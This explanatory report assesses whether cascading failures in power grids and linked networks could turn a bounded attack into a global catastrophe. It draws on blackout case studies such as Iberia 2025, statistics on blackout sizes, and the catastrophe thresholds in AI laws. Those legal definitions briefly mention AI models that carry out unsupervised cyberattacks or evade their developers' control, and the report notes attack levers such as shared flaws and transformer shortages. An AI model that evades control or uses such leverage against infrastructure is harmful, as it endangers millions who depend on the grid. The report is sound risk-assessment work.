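# Cascading infrastructure failures as a route from a bounded attack to global harm

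## What has to be estimated, and in what units

In a cascading failure, or cascade, the failure of one part of a system causes others to fail. The standard example is a power grid. When a transmission line drops out, its current shifts to other lines, and any line already close to its limit may drop out too. Failures can also spread among banks that owe each other money and factories that wait for each other's parts. Engineers study cascades mainly to keep services reliable, while people who study extreme risks are interested in them because a cascade might turn a small attack into a very large disaster.

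A bounded attack is one that does not copy itself and whose direct damage is limited by the attacker's resources, such as money and people. Repair crews can usually reach what it breaks. For such an attack to cause global harm, nearly all of that harm has to come from something other than the attacker.

### Three ways damage grows

The simplest way to do more damage is to use more weapons. Without knock-on effects, ten bombs do at most about ten times the damage of one, and often less, because an attacker tends to hit the best target first. Direct damage reaches global scale only when the attacker has resources on that scale, which in practice means a state with a large nuclear arsenal.

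An attacker using a pathogen or a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine) needs no such stockpile, because both make their own copies. If each infected person infects two others, one infection caused by the attacker leads to more than 8 million new cases in the 23rd round alone. Growth slows when new hosts run short, or when people isolate, vaccinate or patch their machines.

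In a cascade, the harm comes from loads the system already carries, such as the current in power lines, the debts between banks, or the orders a factory has to fill this week. The attacker removes something that supports those loads, and the loads then cause further failures. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews the physics of cascades and describes several mechanisms. A part may fail because it takes on load from a failed neighbor, because it directly depends on something that has stopped, or because too few of its neighbors still work.

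In a simple overload model that the review describes, the load on each network node is the number of shortest routes passing through it. A node can bear at most (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the safety margin. With α = 0.2, a node that starts at 100 can bear 120. If a failure elsewhere diverts 30 more units to it, the node fails, and all the routes that ran through it have to take other paths. The process ends when every surviving node is within its limit.

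Damage is worse when two networks depend on each other, as a power grid and its communications do. Valdez and colleagues explain a 2010 model in which every node relies on a partner in the other network. A share of the first network's nodes, chosen at random, fails. Nodes that this cuts off from the largest connected cluster also fail, and each failure disables a partner in the second network. This cuts off more nodes there, and the damage spreads back to the first network. Part of both networks survives if the initial loss is below a critical share, but at that share both collapse abruptly. Near that point, the decline slows for a while before speeding up, and a small intervention during the slow period might still halt it.

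Valdez and colleagues stress that these are simplified models, which can show which mechanisms are possible but not predict how a particular grid will behave. The models still give a reason to distrust any fixed multiplier. Near a critical point, slightly more initial damage can make the outcome far worse, but once the network is down, further damage does little except lengthen the repair.

### Where a cascade stops

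Epidemics and cascading failures both spread through networks, but a cascade is more confined. An infected traveler can start a new outbreak in another city, whereas a failed power line only shifts its load onto other lines, and the load can go only where there are wires. A blackout in North America cannot overload a line in Europe, because no line joins the two grids. A cascade therefore stops at the edge of its network, or earlier if no more parts are overloaded.

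The edge may be further away than a map of the grid suggests, though. In Italy's 2003 blackout, as Valdez and colleagues recount, the loss of power disrupted communication and transport, which in turn made the grid fail faster, so the relevant edge was that of the combined system. For finance and trade, the edge may be very far away, since banks and manufacturers have links on every continent. The edge does limit a cascade, but how much that limits the harm depends on the network.

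In a common-cause failure, many parts fail at once because they share a flaw or a supplier. People often confuse this with a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. A faulty software update, for example, can crash computers on five continents even if they have never communicated with each other. Using different equipment from different suppliers helps prevent this kind of failure. Cutting the links between systems would stop a cascade, but it doesn't help when every system already contains the flaw.

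Cascades and failures caused by a shared flaw can look alike from the outside. Valdez and colleagues mention co-susceptibility, a statistic from power-grid research that measures the tendency of a group of components to fail together. Two lines might have high co-susceptibility because one overloads the other or because both have the same defective part, and an investigator could not tell which from the statistic alone. The two can also combine, when a shared flaw knocks out parts in several places and each loss starts its own cascade.

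### Measuring the damage

For any one event, the basic measures are the number of people affected, the duration, and the depth of loss, meaning the fraction of normal service that people go without. A city that gets electricity for twelve hours a day has a depth of loss of one half. Multiplying the three gives person-hours of lost service, which is useful for comparing events. But ten million people without power for 6 hours and one million without it for 60 hours both come to 60 million person-hours, and the second event is probably much more dangerous, because batteries run flat and generators run out of fuel. An assessor should therefore record the three numbers separately as well as their product.

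The consequences are measured in deaths and money. Deaths should be counted as excess deaths, meaning those above the number expected without the event, because death certificates seldom mention a blackout. Money is easier to add up but more ambiguous, since it can mean repair costs, firms' lost output, or the fall in share prices, and these can differ greatly for the same event.

The amplification factor is total damage divided by the damage the trigger caused directly. Suppose an attack destroys $10 million of equipment, and the blackout that follows costs households and businesses another $990 million. Total damage is $1 billion, and the amplification factor is 100.

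A high factor does not imply a great disaster. A $1,000 fault that causes $1 million of losses has a factor of 1,000, but few people outside the company will hear of it. For deaths, the factor is often undefined, because many triggers kill nobody directly and the divisor is then zero. It is better to give the total number of deaths.

### What counts as catastrophic

Recent AI laws define "catastrophic" with numerical thresholds that are low by the standards of global risk. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. The harm must come from a single incident, so the definition doesn't cover many small AI harms that could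 add up.

The definition also covers that harm only if the AI model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack on a power grid in which a person closely directed the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, whatever the death toll.

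New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, now has the same threshold. The original version set it at 100 people or $1 billion, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and an amendment lowered the first figure to more than 50. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in the value of equity as damage, so a stock market crash after an attack would add nothing to the total. It is also not obvious, in either state, that output firms never produced counts as lost property, although it is a large part of the cost of a long blackout.

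OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, sets a higher threshold. It concerns "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Economic damage" fits cascades better than "property" because it plainly includes lost output. The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company had begun a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify the company's newest model.

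OpenAI also uses the lower bar in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with the new laws. That bar is more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses. The framework notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so readers have to check which OpenAI document is using the term.

Writers on global catastrophe set much higher thresholds. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, excludes an event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, but counts one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, even if some regions escape unharmed. It leaves the cases in between undecided. Inflation since 2008 would raise the dollar figures by roughly half, which hardly matters at this scale. Stricter thresholds use a share of the world's population,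 which is a little over 8 billion.

| Threshold | People | Money | People, as a multiple of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | more than 50 dead or seriously injured | more than $1 billion | 1 |
| Preparedness Framework | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars | 40 or more |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, does not qualify | 10,000 dead | $10 billion | 200 |
| Bostrom and Ćirković, qualifies | 10 million dead | $10 trillion | 200,000 |
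| 1% of world population | over 80 million dead | none | 1.6 million |
| 10% of world population | over 800 million dead | none | 16 million |

The lowest figure that clearly counts as global is more than five orders of magnitude above the legal bar in people and four in money. The 1% threshold is almost another order of magnitude higher in people, and the 10% threshold is one more above that. An incident could kill 50,000 people, a thousand times the number in the California statute, and still fall short of 10 million by a factor of 200. A legislature has good reasons to care about 51 deaths, but a finding that an attack on infrastructure could be "catastrophic" under SB 53 is almost no help in judging whether it could be a global catastrophe.

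For cascades, the most useful threshold is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, because an event that cannot reach it cannot reach the population thresholds either. In the attack with $10 million of direct damage, cascades would have to multiply the damage by 100 to reach $1 billion, the dollar figure in the state laws. They would have to multiply it by 20,000 to reach $200 billion, about the least that "hundreds of billions" can mean, and by one million to reach $10 trillion.

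### The estimates an assessor needs

Six estimates would settle most of the question.

1. Spread: how many people lose a service, and how much of it they lose. This depends largely on where the edge of the network lies.
2. Duration, in hours, days or months until service returns. A single figure can mislead here, since the last tenth of customers may wait much longer than the rest.
3. Excess deaths per million people for a given length of outage. The rate probably climbs as stocks of fuel, water and medicine run down, so one cannot simply multiply the toll of the first day.
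4. The attacker's advantage over accident, as a ratio: the damage from a well-chosen trigger divided by the damage from a random fault of the same size. Much of the evidence on cascades comes from accidents, so without this ratio it is hard to apply to attacks.
5. AI's contribution, meaning the difference between what an attacker could do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. OpenAI's framework has a test of this kind, which it calls "net new": the harm must be one that the same actor could not cause at that scale or cost with existing tools.
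6. Joint failure: the probability that several networks fail at the same time, and the extra harm if they do.

The more people an outage affects, the lower the death rate needed to reach a given toll. To kill 10 million people, an outage that affects 50 million has to kill one in five of them. If it affects 500 million, it has to kill one in fifty, and if it affects 5 billion, one in five hundred. A global catastrophe by this route therefore needs either a very high death rate in one region or a failure that covers a large part of the world.

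The probability of joint failure matters a lot, and it is also the estimate most sensitive to a hidden assumption, which is that failures are independent. Suppose each of three separate grids has a 1 in 100 chance of a long blackout in a given year. If the grids are independent, the chance that all three have one in the same year is 1 in a million. Now suppose they share a piece of equipment with a flaw, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers it in all three grids that year. The chance of losing all three is then about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times higher, although each grid's own record would look almost the same.

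## Measuring how far blackouts spread

Power grids are the best place to start estimating spread, because engineers have investigated large blackouts in detail for decades and regulators have recorded their sizes. Nearly all of these blackouts were accidents, so they show how far a failure can spread without anyone directing it.

### How a failure spreads through a grid

On an alternating-current (AC) grid, power divides among all the available paths, so when a line fails, operators have only limited control over which others take up its load. An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags, sometimes far enough to touch a tree. Protective relays measure current and voltage and open a circuit breaker when either goes out of bounds. This protects the line from damage but shifts its power onto other lines.

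Cascades can also spread through a drop in frequency. All the large generators on an AC grid turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 or 60 cycles a second. When power stations produce less than customers use, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too low, generators disconnect because running slowly can damage them, which worsens the shortage. The usual defense is automatic load shedding, in which relays cut off some customers so the rest can keep power.

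Voltage depends on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment without doing net work. Some equipment produces reactive power and some absorbs it. A surplus raises the voltage nearby, and a shortfall lowers it. Long lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltage can climb dangerously when demand is low. Relays disconnect equipment when voltage is too high or too low.

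The main safeguard against spreading blackouts is a planning rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N components in service to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. For example, if a city uses 240 MW and is supplied by three identical lines that can each carry 100 MW, each line carries 80 MW. Losing one line would put 120 MW on each of the other two and overload them, so the grid violates the rule. Under N-1, the three lines can deliver at most 200 MW between them, even though their combined capacity is 300 MW. After a component is lost, operators have to adjust the system so that it could withstand another loss.

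Passing the N-1 test does not show that a grid can withstand two components failing together, or a first failure that triggers others in a way the operators' calculations leave out. On the morning of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the grid passed the N-1 test in all the operators' coordinated calculations, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

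The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts found no single root cause.

Voltages in Spain had been fluctuating noticeably since 10:30. According to ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), power and frequency then oscillated from 12:03 to 12:07 and again from 12:19 to 12:21. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) summarizes the panel's analysis of these oscillations. A converter, which connects equipment to the grid electronically, forced the first oscillation at about 0.63 cycles a second. The second, at about 0.2 cycles a second, was a swing between whole regions of the European grid.

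Following an agreed procedure, operators in Spain and France switched on extra lines, reduced the flow between the two countries, and set the direct-current (DC) link between them to carry a fixed amount of power. The oscillations died down, but voltage rose because there were now more lines and each carried less. It was still within the permitted range (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*).

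Spain's defenses against high voltage were weak that day. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Renewable plants ran at a "fixed power factor", meaning they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Operators manually switched the shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was in use.

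In the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha calculate the effect on the voltage balance. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of real power, so the cut removed about 100 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) of absorption. The rest of the cascade took less than half a minute.

| Time | Event |
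|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France and Morocco open |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France stops carrying power |

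The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power. When they disconnected, voltage rose at other plants, whose relays disconnected them too, and each loss raised the voltage further. Albustami and Taha contrast this cascade in Spain, to which lines with too little load contributed, with the usual cascade of overloaded lines.

Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its high-voltage side was only 417.9 kV, well below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. Overvoltage relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the network behind it, where it can be quite different. Operators' routine N-1 checks do not include those relays, so a grid can pass them and collapse the same day. Badly chosen settings also contributed. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements.

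Load shedding, which cuts off customers to correct a shortage of generation, started automatically in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research center UKERC, quotes the panel's finding that much more inertia, which heavy spinning machines provide, would not have kept the two countries synchronized with their neighbors.

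The cascade stopped near the French border. A small area of southwest France had a very brief disruption, and according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. When relays detected that Spain's grid was no longer synchronized with France's, they opened the AC lines between the two countries.

That left a working grid next door to help with the restart. The first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the connection to Morocco at 13:04. Portugal relied at first on black start, which means restarting without outside power. The two plants able to do this succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00, about 12 and 16 hours after the collapse. Some customers waited a little longer. The Spanish operator, Red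 Eléctrica (2025), reported that 99.95% of demand had been restored by 07:00.

According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW. The Granada disconnection removed 355 MW, so the amplification factor, measured in power, was nearly 90. It was that high more because of the state of the grid at 12:32 than because of the transformer. On an ordinary day, the grid should have absorbed a 355 MW loss without cutting off anyone.

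### The largest blackouts on record

*Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) reports that a tree touching a line triggered Italy's 2003 blackout, which affected 56 million people, and that a software failure in a warning system triggered North America's the same year, which affected 55 million. It gives a figure of 620 million for India's 2012 blackout. The table adds later events. Its figures for people and hours are approximate because sources differ on both.

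| Blackout | People affected | Hours | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 30–31 July 2012 | 620 million in the area affected on the second day | 13.5 on the first day | Overloaded transmission lines |
| Pakistan, 23 January 2023 | 220 to 244 million | Up to a day | Voltage and frequency disturbance |
| Italy, 28 September 2003 | 56 million | Up to 18 | Tree contact, then overloaded lines |
| North America, 14 August 2003 | 50 to 55 million | 2 hours to 4 days, depending on place | Failed alarm software, trees touching lines |
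| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | 55 to 60 million | About 10 for most, up to 17 | Excessive voltage |
| Cuba, 6 July 2026 | 10 million | Unclear | Aging plants and fuel shortage |

The figure of 620 million for the Indian blackout is too high because it counts everyone who lived in the affected states, where many homes had no electricity. The number who lost supply may have been nearer to half that, but it was probably still the largest blackout in history. The uncorrected figure was about 9% of the world's population at the time.

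The table shows a selection of blackouts and does not rank them. Blackouts in Bangladesh (2014 and 2022), Java (2019) and Pakistan (2015 and 2021) each affected more than 100 million people. No blackout in 2026 has come close to that. Cuba's grid has collapsed repeatedly this year, and NewsRadio 1110 KFAB's *Cuba's National Electrical Grid Collapses, Leaving Millions Without Power* (2026) attributes the country's fuel shortage to a US oil blockade. Ghana, with roughly 35 million people, had a nationwide outage on July 29. These cases suggest that nationwide blackouts are not especially rare. UKERC cites an estimate of one or two major outages a year worldwide, each affecting a large region or an entire country.

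Most of the blackouts in the table ended within a day. Relays had disconnected equipment before it was damaged, so most of it could run again once operators had restored the grid. Storms, by contrast, break a great deal of equipment in a smaller area. After Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, about 6.7 million customers in the Philippines lost some 6.3 billion customer-hours of electricity, an average of 39 days each. India's first outage in 2012 affected over 400 million people for at most 13.5 hours, or about 5.4 billion person-hours. The typhoon's total was higher, although the number of customers it cut off was about one sixtieth of the number of people affected in India.

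Spread and duration may be nearly independent in general. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found no significant correlation between size and duration in records from 1984 to 2006. An assessor therefore cannot simply combine the widest blackout on record with the longest one to get a worst case. A single event that matched both would need a cascade, plus widespread physical damage or something else that prevents a restart.

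### The statistics of blackout size

A handful of famous blackouts isn't enough to estimate how likely a larger one is, so researchers have used the full records. These come mostly from North America, where companies must report any disturbance above a certain size.

If blackout sizes followed an exponential distribution, each additional gigawatt would cut the probability by the same factor, and very large blackouts would practically never happen. The records look quite different. They have a heavy tail, in which probability falls only as a power of size:

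P(blackout larger than x) ∝ x^(−α)

With α = 1, a blackout ten times larger is ten times rarer. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016), Carreras, Newman and Dobson estimated α from 22 years of records. Their estimates range from 0.8 to 0.95 for the number of customers disconnected, depending on the region and the method, and from 0.8 to 1.2 for lost power. Hines and colleagues also found strong support for a power law over an exponential distribution, and no decline in the frequency of large blackouts over the period.

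Carreras and colleagues define risk as probability times cost, and argue that cost rises at least in proportion to size. If cost is proportional to size and α is 1, a blackout ten times larger is ten times rarer and ten times more expensive, so large blackouts contribute as much risk as small ones. At a lower exponent, such as 0.9, they contribute more. In the data for western North America, blackouts above 1,000 MW carried more risk than medium-sized ones.

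The exponent also determines whether blackout size has a finite mean. If α is 1 or less, a power law without an upper limit has an infinite mean, and the average of the recorded blackouts never stabilizes, however many are collected. Carreras and colleagues advise against using mean blackout size at all. But they also cite higher estimates of α for customers, 1.14 from Hines and colleagues and 1.3 from another group, and either would give a finite mean. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) also concludes that the mean is finite. The data include too few very large blackouts to determine whether this is correct.

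A line fitted to blackout sizes gives impossible results when extended too far. For customers across North America, Carreras and colleagues obtain α = 0.82 for blackouts above 90,000 customers, of which there were 252 in 22 years. Extrapolated, this gives a blackout of 140 million customers, about the number in the whole United States in 2006, once every 36 years. It also gives a blackout of 1.4 billion customers, far more than North America has, once every 240 years. The fit does not account for the size of the network, so the analyst has to cut the curve off at the total number of customers.

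It is harder to determine where the curve bends before that point. Carreras and colleagues note that no blackout has covered all or almost all of a North American interconnection, one of the continent's large AC grids. Such an event might be extremely unlikely, or it might be just rare enough not to have happened yet. Hines and colleagues calculated that the largest blackout to expect in a century would be 186,000 MW, which is three times the size of the 2003 blackout and about 40% of average US demand. Their estimate is based on 23 years of data and assumes that the power law holds for blackouts that large.

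*Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar heavy tails in outage data from New Zealand, China and Norway, and in seven years of pan-European data. But *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) found that a power law fit only the largest 15% of European failures when measured by energy not supplied, and less than 10% when measured by lost power.

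Researchers disagree about why blackout sizes have a heavy tail. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) attributes it to cascading, as each failure weakens the system and makes the next more likely. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* attributes it to city sizes, which follow a power law. When a cascade breaks the grid into islands, the number of people who lose power depends largely on the biggest city in the failed island, so blackout sizes have a tail similar to that of city sizes. If cascading produces the tail, giant blackouts would be more common on a more heavily stressed grid. If city sizes produce it, a blackout's size depends heavily on where the grid splits, and the tail should change little unless the cities do.

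### A simple model of propagation

Researchers often represent a cascade as a branching process, the same mathematics that describes a family tree or the early stage of an epidemic. Each failure causes, on average, λ further failures in the next round. One initial failure leads to λ in the first round, λ² in the second and λ³ in the third. If λ is below 1, the expected total is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

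At λ = 0.5, the total damage is twice the initial damage, and at λ = 0.9 it is ten times. This ratio is an amplification factor counted in failed components, and it becomes very sensitive to λ as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the total by about a tenth, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles it. The previous section's example needed an amplification of one million to reach $10 trillion, which would require a λ of 0.999999 and a network with at least a million components.

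These are averages, and few cascades are close to them. If the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counting chance events, then at λ = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause nothing else. Most of the rest stop after a few more. A small number of very long cascades bring the mean up to ten.

At λ = 1, every cascade still ends eventually, but the expected total is infinite and the sizes follow a power law. Above 1, a cascade in an infinite network may never end, with a probability of about 18% at λ = 1.1. In a real network, such a cascade continues until nothing is left to fail or the grid has split into pieces that no longer affect each other. The formula 1/(1 − λ) does not apply when λ is above 1, and the size of the network determines the damage.

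The second reason to cut off the tail is that cascades eventually stop. Well below λ = 1, they die out by themselves, and the largest blackouts become exponentially rare. Near or above λ = 1, the size of the network limits them. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model by Dobson and others in which every failure adds load to the remaining components. The branching process approximates this model, and a power law appears only at a critical level of loading. A grid with the same lines and power stations can therefore be quite safe one afternoon and close to critical on another, as its load changes.

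Measured values of λ are well below 1. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports a value of 0.28 from records of real line outages, which implies an average total of 1.4 line outages for each initial one. Counting the initial outages, 26% of events involved more than one line and 0.7% involved ten or more. Cascading roughly doubled the probability of more than one outage and raised the probability of more than five about tenfold.

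Putting 0.28 into the formula doesn't rule out large cascades, because the figure averages over many ordinary days, when the grid has plenty of margin, and a blackout tends to come on a day when it has little. The figure also covers only line outages. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) modeled line outages together with lost load and isolated parts of the network. In its example, propagation was stronger than for any one of these alone, so the system was closer to criticality than an estimate from line outages would indicate. Such an estimate would have missed most of the Iberian cascade, in which the important failures were power plants disconnecting.

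### The limit of a synchronous area

An electrical cascade can spread no further than its synchronous area, the region whose power plants run in step on one AC grid. A change in frequency reaches every generator in the area, and power lost in one place must be replaced from elsewhere in the same area. Lines to other areas are either DC links or absent.

A DC link has a converter at each end that switches power between AC and DC, and operators set how much power the link carries. The grids on either side can run at different frequencies, so one can collapse without pulling the other out of step. The neighbor may still lose imported power, but this is much like suddenly losing a power station, and a well-run grid keeps reserves for that. The link can also worsen a failure by drawing power from the failing grid. In 2025, the DC link between Spain and France kept carrying power to France for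 about three seconds after the AC lines had opened.

India's synchronous area serves the most people, more than 1.4 billion. Continental Europe's serves very roughly 600 million, counting Turkey and Ukraine. China has several areas, and the largest may serve around 500 million. The Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rocky Mountains, serves about 240 million. The European system that ENTSO-E calls the largest interconnected grid in the world covers 36 countries, but several of them, such as Sweden and Ireland, are not synchronized with the continental grid.

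Synchronous areas have mostly grown over time. In 2012, southern India was a separate synchronous area and kept its power while the north and east lost theirs. India connected the south to the rest of the grid at the end of 2013. Larger areas can share reserves, which makes everyday failures easier to survive, but connecting the south also increased the number of people a single cascade could conceivably reach.

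A single cascade could black out at most about a sixth of humanity, and only if India's entire grid failed. No AC line crosses the Atlantic or the Pacific, and even neighboring synchronous areas often connect only through converters. Japan's grid is divided between 50 and 60 hertz, and Texas has its own grid. A cascade usually stops before it blacks out a whole synchronous area, because a stressed area tends to split along its weaker connections. The Iberian cascade reached about a tenth of the people in its area.

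A blackout across all of India would have to kill about 1 in 140 people to reach 10 million deaths, the number at which an event clearly counts as a global catastrophe. The rate would have to be 1 in 60 in continental Europe and 1 in 24 in the Eastern Interconnection. Blackouts that end within a day kill a far smaller share of people. To black out several of these areas at once, an attacker would need a separate trigger in each or a flaw they share.

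## Estimating how long recovery takes

Most of the largest blackouts ended within a day, and people got through them on stored food, water and battery charge. Most of those stocks would have run out within two weeks. Whether a blackout becomes a disaster probably depends more on how long it lasts than on how far it spreads.

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal affected about 57 million people for around 10 hours, or 570 million person-hours. In Puerto Rico, Hurricane Maria cut off power to about 3.3 million people in 2017 for an average of roughly three months, or 7 billion person-hours. That total was about 12 times higher, even though one seventeenth as many people lost power. An official study later attributed nearly 3,000 excess deaths to the hurricane.

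An outage becomes dangerous when it lasts longer than people can manage without the service, which might be months in one place and a single night in another. In 1998, cable failures left the center of Auckland, New Zealand, short of power for five weeks, but most people who worked there could work elsewhere. In February 2021, a winter storm and outages of up to about four days killed more than 200 people in Texas, most of whom died from the cold.

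### Intact and destroyed equipment

When relays have kept the equipment intact, as they did in Spain and Portugal, operators only have to restart the grid in the right order, which normally takes hours or days. If a storm or an attack destroys equipment, crews have to repair or replace it, which can take months.

Puerto Rico had two island-wide blackouts within a year, with very different recovery times. Recovery from the first, caused by Hurricane Maria, took about 11 months. On April 18, 2018, when that recovery was almost complete, an excavator hit a transmission line and the whole grid went down again, but most customers had power back within about a day.

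### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations need electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can start. According to the US energy regulator FERC, a black-start plant can start without support from the grid. Many are hydroelectric plants or gas turbines with their own diesel generators. Operators start one and use its power to energize a route, called a cranking path, to a larger plant. They connect some customers along the way, because a generator needs load to run steadily.

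The result is a small isolated grid, or island. Operators usually build several at once, then match their voltage, frequency and cycle timing before joining them. In North America, operators must plan the restart in advance under *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* from NERC, which writes the continent's grid reliability rules. The plan must identify each black-start plant and its cranking paths, and explain how nuclear plants will get power from off-site.

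Small electrical islands are fragile. Connecting a town that uses 20 MW barely affects a continental grid, but it adds a fifth to the load of a 100 MW island. The town may also use more than usual at first, because every refrigerator and heater comes on at once. If the generators can't keep up, the island collapses and operators have to start again.

In Spain, eight electrical islands were running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* lists six areas where attempts to restart the grid locally failed and operators had to bring in power from neighboring zones. Some black-start plants were hard to start, and solar and wind plants that operators could not control made the islands unstable. Voice communications also failed at power plants and local distribution companies, which slowed the work. ENTSO-E's expert panel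 recommended realistic black-start tests every three years.

Cold weather and lack of fuel can also prevent a restart. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 designated black-start units, with a capacity of about 19,000 MW, had outages during a winter storm in December 2022. The grid stayed up, so they weren't needed for a restart. About three quarters of them ran on natural gas, and the facilities that supply gas may need electricity themselves. Only three of the 11 coordinators that oversee the US parts of the two grids set a minimum for backup fuel, requiring enough to run for 12 to 16 hours. NERC also found no clear criteria for how long a plant can sit idle in freezing weather before it needs extra protection to start.

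Spain had help from working grids in neighbouring countries, but Pakistan had almost no outside help after its January 2023 blackout and still restored most of its supply in about a day. This is good evidence that a very large grid can restart alone if its equipment is intact. Planners allow for slower recovery. Britain's restoration standard, which takes full effect at the end of 2026, requires the ability to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days.

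### Replacing large transformers

Crews can replace a pole or a stretch of wire in hours or days if they have the parts. Large power transformers, which raise voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it near cities, are much harder to replace. The biggest weigh about 400 tons, so moving one requires special vehicles and a route that can bear the weight. Manufacturers make an average of about 1.3 units of each design, according to the US research agency ARPA-E (2026), so one utility's spare often doesn't suit another.

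*Material and Equipment Unavailability*, part of the Midwest Reliability Organization's 2026 risk assessment, puts the lead time for large substation transformers at more than five years in 2024, up from one to two years before 2020. The organization monitors grids in the central United States and Canada. For some critical components the wait is now seven years or more. A survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie for the second quarter of 2025, summarized in Power Magazine, found lower averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. Small distribution transformers, the kind found near homes, took only about 30 weeks by then, according to ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*.

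These figures describe a normal purchase, and much of the wait is a queue for factory space. After a disaster, a government could move a damaged utility to the front, or a manufacturer might divert a suitable unit built for someone else. A handful of losses would therefore probably take much less than five years to replace. But neither step adds factory capacity. If manufacturers could supply 100 replacements a year, replacing 10 units would take about five weeks, and replacing 500 would take five years. The United States would also depend on foreign factories. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reports that imports were expected to supply 80% of the country's large high-voltage units in 2025.

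Spares can reduce the delay to days. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved three specially designed transformers from Missouri to Texas and had them running in less than six days. Utilities in the US Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which began in 2006, agree to hold a certain number of ordinary spares and sell them to a member that loses transformers in a terrorist attack, if the president declares an emergency. Grid Assurance also keeps spares for utilities that pay a subscription.

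Such schemes work best when losses are few and the spares fit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2023 that some utilities keep no large transformers in reserve because of the cost of buying and moving them. Long delivery times have also run down stocks across the industry, so utilities have less to lend each other, according to MRO's *Equipment Unavailability*. US planning rules require utilities to assess the effect of losing equipment that takes over a year to replace, but MRO points out that the rules do not require a firm solution.

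### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, two weeks after Irma had cut power to much of the island. Maria blacked out nearly all of the roughly 1.5 million electricity customers (households and businesses). The shares below are approximate. The November figure is based on power generation because the utility could not yet count reconnected customers.

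| Date | Customers without power |
|---|---|
| September 20, 2017 | Nearly all |
| October 20 | 80% |
| November 20 | 50% |
| Late December | 45% |
| End of January 2018 | 30% |
| End of February | 10–15% |
| March 20 | 7% |
| Mid-April | 3% |
| End of May | 1% |
| Mid-August | Almost none |

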